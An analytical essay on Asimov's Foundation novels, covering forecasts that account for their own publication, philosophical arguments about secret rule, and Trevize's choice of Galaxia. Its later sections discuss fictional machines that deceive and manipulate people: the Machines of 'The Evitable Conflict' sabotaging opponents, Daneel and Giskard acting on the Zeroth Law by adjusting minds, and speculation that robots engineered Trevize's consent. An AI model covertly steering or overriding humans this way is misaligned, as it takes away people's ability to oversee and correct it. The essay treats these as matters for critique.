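Economists examined the same problem a year after *Second Foundation* appeared. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (both 1954) showed that a forecaster can often allow for the effect of publishing a forecast.

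Suppose that 70 percent of a planet's people would support a war if nobody published a forecast. Publishing one puts some of them off, and the higher the published figure, the more support falls:

actual support = 0.7 − 0.4 × published forecast

| Published forecast | Actual support |
|---|---|
| 70% | 42% |
| 42% | 53.2% |
| 53.2% | 48.7% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 60% |

A forecaster who announces that 70 percent will support the war will be badly wrong, because only 42 percent will then support it. Announcing 42 percent doesn't work either. But if he announces 50 percent, 50 percent will support it, so the forecast is true even after people have heard it and reacted to it. He can find this number by setting the forecast equal to the result, which gives 0.7 / 1.4 = 0.5.

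This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. A graph can show the published forecast along the bottom and actual support up the side, both from 0 to 100 percent. If support changes smoothly with the forecast, the curve must cross the diagonal line where the two are equal. Grunberg and Modigliani handled several quantities at once by using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a more general version of this reasoning.

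A public forecast can fail if people's reactions to it jump. If 70 percent support the war when the forecast is below one half, but only 30 percent support it otherwise, every number the forecaster could publish is wrong. A disciplined party that wanted to embarrass the forecaster might produce such a jump. In a large population, people would more often change their minds at different forecast values, so total support would change gradually. The forecaster must also know how people will react, which is difficult over a thousand years. But a secret forecaster needs much similar knowledge, and the student has it. He can say how the First Foundation will behave now that it knows about its guardians, and he cites a theorem for the hostile minority.

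Publishing a forecast causes more trouble for a planner who wants to choose the outcome. Suppose the Plan requires 60 percent support, but the only honest forecast would produce 50. He can get 60 percent by falsely announcing 25, or get 70 by saying nothing. So he has a reason to lie or keep quiet even though he could publish a true forecast.

The First Speaker calls the student's explanation "quite incomplete" and adds that the Second Foundation must hide because people would resent a ruling class of psychologists and fight it. This reason for secrecy is about keeping power, and it would remain even if the mathematics improved.

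### Kant, Sidgwick and the colonial governor

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not be made public. He argued that if a policy has to be hidden because everyone would resist it, they would probably resist because it threatens them all unjustly. This test applies to policies, so it leaves room for secret details. A police force, for example, can announce that it uses undercover officers without naming them. But the Speakers could not announce that they adjust minds and start wars in order to rule one day. The First Speaker explains that they hide because people would resist them, which Kant considered a sign of injustice.

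The Speakers have another, stronger reason for hiding, which is their fear that the First Foundation will stop trying if it expects to be rescued. Similarly, central banks are sometimes vague about which failing banks they would save, because a firm promise would encourage recklessness. A rescue policy can therefore be just and still work less well when people know about it. This could justify keeping quiet about when help will come, but not altering a baby's mind.

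Kant also noted that passing his test does not make a policy just. Someone with overwhelming power can announce an unjust policy because he need not fear resistance. The Mule's open conquest does not make him better than the Speakers.

Henry Sidgwick gave secrecy its best-known philosophical defense in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). As a utilitarian, he judged acts by their effects on everyone's happiness. He argued that an exception to a moral rule might do good if a few careful people made it quietly, but harm if everybody heard about it and copied them. It could then be right to do in secret what would be wrong to recommend in public. Sidgwick saw that spreading this doctrine was dangerous too, and concluded that it should also be kept fairly secret. The Speakers go just as far, since the First Speaker tells his student that nobody in the classroom ever mentions the political reason for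 the Second Foundation's hiding.

Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), after the residences of British colonial governors. It divides society into a small class that knows the real reasons for its rules and a large one that only lives under them. The governors treat other people's moral beliefs as tools for getting good results, and those people never learn enough to object. Sidgwick's defenders can reply that openness is worth giving up to avoid thousands of years of misery. That reply is hard to dismiss if the governors are right about the misery, but keeping everyone else ignorant also makes the governors' mistakes harder to find.

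### Who corrects the Speakers?

The Speakers do check one another's mathematics. Five boards examine any proposed change to the Plan, and its author must defend it against a "merciless attack." After two years they examine it again, and if it passes, they add it to the Plan without the author's name. But the boards judge a change by whether it serves the Plan, and a Speaker must love the Plan to hold office. Students grow up in seclusion, and the First Speaker admits that their teachers filter everything they learn about the outside world. An organization that selects and educates its members this way is unlikely to produce anyone who questions whether psychologists should rule the galaxy.

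The Second Foundation still makes serious mistakes. The First Speaker who defeated the Mule had earlier misjudged him. He did not know that the Mule could control people who were out of sight, or that the Mule was sterile and deeply bitter about it. He tells the Mule that millions died on Tazenda because of this failure. He is disgusted with himself, but he is still First Speaker, and the survivors don't know he exists.

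Democracies usually let a few outsiders inspect their secret services. The Speakers would be difficult to inspect because they could adjust an inspector's mind. Mind Static, which Darell invented and uses to shield his house, could protect the inspector, and Kleise's brain-wave studies had already shown that outsiders could detect some of the tampering. Palver expects the First Foundation to lose interest in both now that it thinks it has no one to use them against. He tells the student that Mind Static will be almost forgotten within a century.

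## Why Trevize chooses Galaxia over both Foundations

Palver was wrong about Mind Static. *Foundation's Edge* (1982) takes place about 120 years after his prediction, and by then the First Foundation has secretly developed a shield that protects a whole warship from mental adjustment. Its mayor, Harla Branno, and a young councilman, Golan Trevize, both suspect that the Second Foundation still exists. Trevize notices that Seldon's latest recording describes the current crisis correctly in every detail. After the Mule, a forecast made five centuries earlier shouldn't be that accurate unless somebody is making events match it. Branno arrests Trevize for saying so, then sends him to look for the Second Foundation.

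On Trantor, a Speaker named Stor Gendibal has found something similar. Even with the Second Foundation's corrections, history should stray from the Plan now and then, but it has hardly strayed at all. In 1936 Ronald Fisher found the same kind of clue in Gregor Mendel's counts of pea plants, which fitted Mendel's theory of heredity more closely than chance would normally allow. Gendibal concludes that a group stronger than the Second Foundation, which turns out to be Gaia, is protecting the Plan for its own reasons.

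### How Gaia works

Gaia is a planet whose people, animals, plants and rocks share one consciousness. Humans have the largest part in it and rocks the smallest. Bliss, the young woman who explains this to Trevize, has her own body, sense of humor and preferences, and she begins a romance with Trevize's companion, the historian Janov Pelorat. She can also draw on what the rest of the planet knows and feels, and in *Foundation and Earth* (1986) she refers to herself as "I/we/Gaia." Galaxia would extend this shared consciousness to every inhabited world, and perhaps to the stars and the gas between them.

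Gaians give up most of their privacy, and they can hardly want something that the rest of Gaia rejects. In chapter 1 of *Foundation and Earth*, Trevize says he would hate to be a dispensable part of a larger organism. Gaians compare themselves to the cells of a body, but this doesn't resolve his objection. A body does no wrong to a cell it sheds because the cell can't mind, whereas a Gaian such as Bliss can mind being discarded.

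Gaia's ethics come from robots, which must follow three laws in Asimov's robot stories: a robot must not injure a human being or let one come to harm, it must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Robots helped the first Gaians develop their shared mind, and Gaia adopted a wider version of the first law that covers all life. *Isaac Asimov thought originally* (2012) attributes the Gaians' readiness to put the whole planet before themselves to this training.

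The law also leaves Gaia unable to decide the galaxy's future, because forcing a shared mind on quadrillions of people might harm them, and leaving them alone might let them harm one another. Gaia therefore looks for an outsider to choose.

### One man's decision

In chapter 19 of *Foundation's Edge*, Gaia brings three ships together in space. Branno's shield and Gendibal's mental power have reached a stalemate. Sura Novi, a farm woman traveling with Gendibal, turns out to be a Gaian agent who can maintain it. Trevize must decide which side wins. Novi tells him that an empire run from Terminus would be a military one, "eventually destroyed by strife," and that the Second Foundation's empire would be a "perpetual living death by calculation." Amazing Stories, which quotes the speech, suggests that Asimov may have rigged the debate, since none of the speakers makes a very good case.

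Trevize also has only three options. In *Forward and Backward with the Foundation*, a sequel to his essay on psychohistory, Rosenfelder points out that none of them would give individuals as much freedom as possible. Each includes some group that knows better than everyone else. Nobody suggests letting the worlds go their separate ways, or asking their inhabitants.

Gaia chooses Trevize because he can reach the right conclusion from too little evidence. The novels treat this as a real gift, but they don't give a tally of his past judgments, and even a perfect record could be due to luck. Suppose a quadrillion people each make forty yes-or-no decisions by tossing a coin. The chance of getting all forty right is 1 in 2<sup>40</sup>, or about one in 1.1 trillion, so roughly 900 people would have perfect records. Someone who searched the galaxy for a man who is always right could easily find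 one of these 900, and his next guess would be no better than anyone else's.

Even if Trevize's gift is real, it would only make him a good adviser, because knowing what would be best for people doesn't give him their permission to do it.

### Could anyone reverse the choice?

Trevize explains in chapter 20 that he chose Galaxia because it was the only one of the three choices he could take back. Either Foundation might have imposed its empire quickly, while Galaxia would take so long to form that there would be time to discover a mistake and stop.

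This is a respectable way to decide under uncertainty. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping an option open has a value of its own when people expect to learn more later. But the value depends on somebody being able to use the option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Galaxia is equally likely to turn out well, which is worth 10 points, or badly, which costs 20, and that the alternatives are worth 0. If r is the chance that somebody reverses a bad outcome in time, at no cost, the expected value of choosing Galaxia is:

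0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 × (1 − r) = 10r − 5

Choosing Galaxia gains 5 points if someone will certainly be able to stop it, and loses 5 if no one will. Trevize therefore needs a better than even chance that someone will be able to stop it.

Gaia immediately makes that less likely by adjusting the minds of Branno and Gendibal, who lead the two powers most capable of resisting it. Each goes home pleased with a minor victory and believing that Gaia doesn't exist. Trevize and Pelorat still know the truth, but they have only one small ship. Gaia might listen if Trevize changed his mind, since it worked so hard to get his decision, but he will live for decades and the project will take centuries. After his death, Gaia would have to decide for itself whether the project should continue.

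Time may not help as much as Trevize hopes. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology early on, when they don't know enough about its effects, but that changing it has become difficult by the time they do. Critics of Galaxia would have the best evidence when most of the galaxy already belonged to it. Its members would probably not complain, since they would feel about it as Bliss feels about Gaia.

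If Novi is right in her speech, the First Foundation's empire would eventually destroy itself. Trevize also overlooks that, although this would be terrible for the people living through it, their descendants could then try something else. A finished Galaxia would have no outsiders to replace it and no expected end. His argument is a reason to start Galaxia slowly, but not a reason to finish it.

Trevize does look for a better reason for his choice, and *Foundation and Earth* follows his search. Somebody has removed every reference to Earth from the library on Trantor. Gaia denies doing it, and Trevize refuses to trust his decision until he knows who did. Rosenfelder dates both *Foundation's Edge* and *Foundation and Earth* to 498 of the Foundation Era, so Trevize finishes reviewing his decision centuries before Galaxia could be complete.

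### The invader

Trevize finds Earth radioactive and lifeless, and discovers a robot, R. Daneel Olivaw, living inside its moon. In the final chapter he explains the flaw in psychohistory to Daneel. Its two acknowledged axioms are that the population is large enough and that it doesn't know the forecast. Both rest on an unstated third axiom, that humans are the only intelligent species in the galaxy. If another species arrived, Seldon's equations wouldn't describe its behavior, and the Plan "would have no meaning," as quoted in Amazing Stories. Trevize expects that invaders from another galaxy would find humans fighting one another and defeat them all. He concludes that only Galaxia could meet an invasion with its full strength, because nobody could turn it against itself.

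Asimov originally left aliens out of the Foundation stories for reasons unrelated to the plot. Greg Bear recalled at the 1996 panel that Campbell didn't want his magazine to feature aliens who were smarter than humans. *Isaac Asimov and the Current State of Space Science Fiction* (Inaba, 2023) adds that Asimov thought readers would take encounters with aliens as a metaphor for racism. Forty years later, Asimov made the absence of aliens a hidden assumption of Seldon's mathematics.

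The assumption was already false in Asimov's fictional history. David Brin and the panel's moderator, Joseph Miller, recalled "Blind Alley" (1945), in which an imperial official helps a nonhuman race escape to the Magellanic Clouds, two small galaxies near our own. Robots are another intelligence, and they had influenced human history for thousands of years before Seldon was born. Rosenfelder thinks that they derail psychohistory and that Asimov never seems to have noticed.

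Even if Trevize is right to fear invasion, that is a reason for worlds to cooperate, which they can do without sharing a mind. Asimov's own historical examples support this. In "Unification," a 1987 editorial that Reger summarizes, he argued that the Greek cities fell to Macedon and then Rome because they wouldn't unite, while the thirteen American states grew strong by giving up some of their powers. Those states formed a federation without joining their citizens' minds. Some thirty Greek cities had also defeated a Persian invasion in 480 and 479 BC with only a temporary alliance.

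Galaxia's advantage over an alliance would be preventing betrayal. Allied worlds can make a separate peace with invaders, and among twenty-five million worlds some probably would. If one world in a thousand changed sides, the invaders would gain 25,000 worlds, but the alliance would keep 99.9 percent of its members. Complete unity therefore matters only if a single traitor can do enormous damage, as the Mule could.

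*Foundation's Edge* reveals that the Mule was a Gaian who broke away, so Trevize is too confident that nobody could turn Galaxia against itself. Closer connections might also make an attack worse, since an enemy who controlled one part could perhaps reach the others through it. The worlds could also form an alliance long before Galaxia was ready to defend them.

The novel ends with a hint that the danger is closer. Trevize says there should be enough time if the enemy isn't already here, then avoids the eyes of Fallom, a child he brought from the planet Solaria. Solarians descend from humans, but they have altered themselves so that each person is both male and female and can power machines with an organ in the brain. They live alone on huge estates and kill visitors. After enough changes of this kind, descendants of humans could become the second intelligent species.

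Daneel's plans make the hint more disturbing. His brain is wearing out, and he intends to merge it with Fallom's to live long enough to oversee the creation of Galaxia. If Fallom is a threat, the merger would put that threat in charge of humanity's defense. Asimov never wrote a sequel that settled whether Fallom is dangerous.

### Daneel and the Zeroth Law

Asimov wrote about benevolent machine rule long before he connected it to the Foundation. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great computers called the Machines manage Earth's economy. Small errors appear, and the robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that they are deliberate. The Machines are using them to reduce their opponents' influence and remove them from their jobs, because they have extended the first law from individual people to humanity and believe that humanity needs them. The world's political leader, Stephen Byerley,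 is horrified. Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, because it could end war.

Daneel, who began as a detective's partner in *The Caves of Steel* (1954), and a telepathic robot named Giskard reach the same principle in *Robots and Empire* (1985). Their Zeroth Law forbids a robot to harm humanity or, by doing nothing, let it come to harm. It takes priority over the law that protects individuals. The idea is so contrary to their design that they can hardly discuss it. In an exchange that *Isaac Asimov thought originally* quotes, Giskard faintly asks Daneel to "go no further." Giskard later lets a plot to make Earth slowly radioactive go ahead, because it will push people to settle the galaxy. His uncertainty about whether this will help humanity destroys his brain, but before he stops working, he gives Daneel his power to read and adjust minds.

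Over the following 20,000 years, Daneel helps bring about both psychohistory and Gaia. In the last chapter of *Foundation and Earth*, he explains that the Zeroth Law is flawed because a robot can estimate an injury to a person but can't easily tell what harms humanity, which is an abstraction. Inaba notes that Giskard had raised this difficulty at the start.

Galaxia would turn humanity into a single being whose condition a robot could judge. One reason this attracts Daneel is that it would simplify his work, which has little to do with what people want.

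At the 1996 panel, Brin said he suspected that the robots had manufactured Trevize's consent. He argued that their older laws still trouble them, so they would feel better if a human ordered them to do what they had already decided to do. He proposed that they raised Trevize to believe he was always right and then asked for his decision. Miller found this plausible, but said Daneel must then have had some psychohistory of his own. Brin agreed, and asked how else the robots could have kept the Empire stable for so long. Miller then suggested that they had some direct knowledge of the future and knew it had to be one of the three choices. Brin replied that this was what the robots told Trevize, as one would expect them to.

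Nothing in the novels shows robots raising Trevize, and he dislikes Galaxia, which would be odd if they had trained him to approve it. Daneel says that he arranged for Trevize to face the decision but did not interfere with the decision. Brin's last reply is harder to dismiss. Daneel founded Gaia, and Gaia brought Trevize to the meeting, decided when it would happen and presented the options. With that much control, Daneel could do a lot to get the result he wanted without touching Trevize's mind.

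### What Asimov made of it

About ten years after the 1976 conversation, Asimov added an answer explaining his change of direction. He told Ingersoll's contributors that by the 1980s he had decided psychohistory "would get nowhere" unless human ways of thought and social systems changed fundamentally. From *Foundation's Edge* onward, he therefore gave it less attention and compared the societies of the two Foundations and Gaia. Seldon's equations work only if human reactions stay the same, so a change deep enough to save humanity would also make his forecasts useless.

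Reger reads Galaxia as the end point of a belief in unification that runs through all of Asimov's work. Earth's nations merge into a world government, settled planets merge into an empire, and finally people merge into a common mind. Reger thinks Galaxia also avoids the authoritarian rule of an empire because Gaians remain self-aware. He compares Galaxia to Plato's good city, which, like a good soul, has parts that work together under reason.

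Asimov favored larger governments. In his 1987 editorial, he concluded that he would rather have "a distant bureaucrat" govern him than a neighborhood bully. But a distant bureaucrat appeals partly because he is far away, while Gaia is inside its members' heads. In "Green Patches" (1950), Asimov had made a planet with a single consciousness the menace. The organism pities humans as fragments of life, much as Gaians pity the people they call Isolates, and it tries to improve humans by absorbing them. In the same conversation with Ingersoll's contributors, Asimov warned that an author doesn't necessarily believe the point of his story. Inaba doubts that the merger was Asimov's own answer, and Reger allows that we may never know whether Asimov thought it possible.

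Brin sees Galaxia as another stage in Asimov's argument with himself. In *The Robots and Foundation Universe* (2015), he describes four successive solutions. Psychohistory steers the masses until unexpected events disrupt the plan. The Second Foundation repairs the plan but becomes a hereditary aristocracy. Robots can supervise the aristocrats without founding dynasties, but the servants have memory and free will while their human masters have neither. Gaia gives humanity power over its own future again but takes away individuality. Brin believed that Asimov would have noticed this flaw too and moved on to a fifth solution.

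The pattern is illuminating, but it simplifies the publishing history. Asimov introduced Gaia in 1982, three years before *Robots and Empire*, in which Daneel starts to become humanity's guardian, so the third and fourth solutions developed together. Brin's account still fits the uneasy ending of *Foundation and Earth* better than Reger's does, because Asimov would have had little reason to finish with Fallom if he had reached his final answer.

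Brin supplied a fifth solution in *Foundation's Triumph* (1999), one of the three authorized sequels. The website Asimov Reviews praises its suggestion that a society of individuals might absorb Gaia, instead of the other way round. In the novel, Seldon bets that people will still be publishing the *Encyclopedia Galactica* in a thousand years. The bet matters because a galaxy with a common memory would hardly need an encyclopedia. Seldon should win, since chapters of *Foundation* quote an edition published on Terminus more than a thousand years after the settlement. But Asimov wrote those extracts decades before he thought of Galaxia, so they are weak evidence of how he meant the story to end.

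The British critic David Langford was less patient with the new direction, complaining in his March 1983 *White Dwarf* review of *Foundation's Edge* that rejecting the Second Empire turned the trilogy into "pointless chronicles of misguided effort." He supposed that Asimov had abandoned the empire because of its fascist implications. Langford is right that Hardin, Bayta and the fifty agents made their sacrifices for a goal that Trevize quickly rejects. Their efforts still had some use, because the Plan kept much of the galaxy orderly while Gaia prepared, which is why Gaia protected it. Darell's and Poli's objections to the Second Foundation had also already given readers of the trilogy reason to distrust the goal. Trevize shares their dislike of hidden rulers, yet his choice depends on Gaia staying hidden and altering the memories of anyone who might oppose it.
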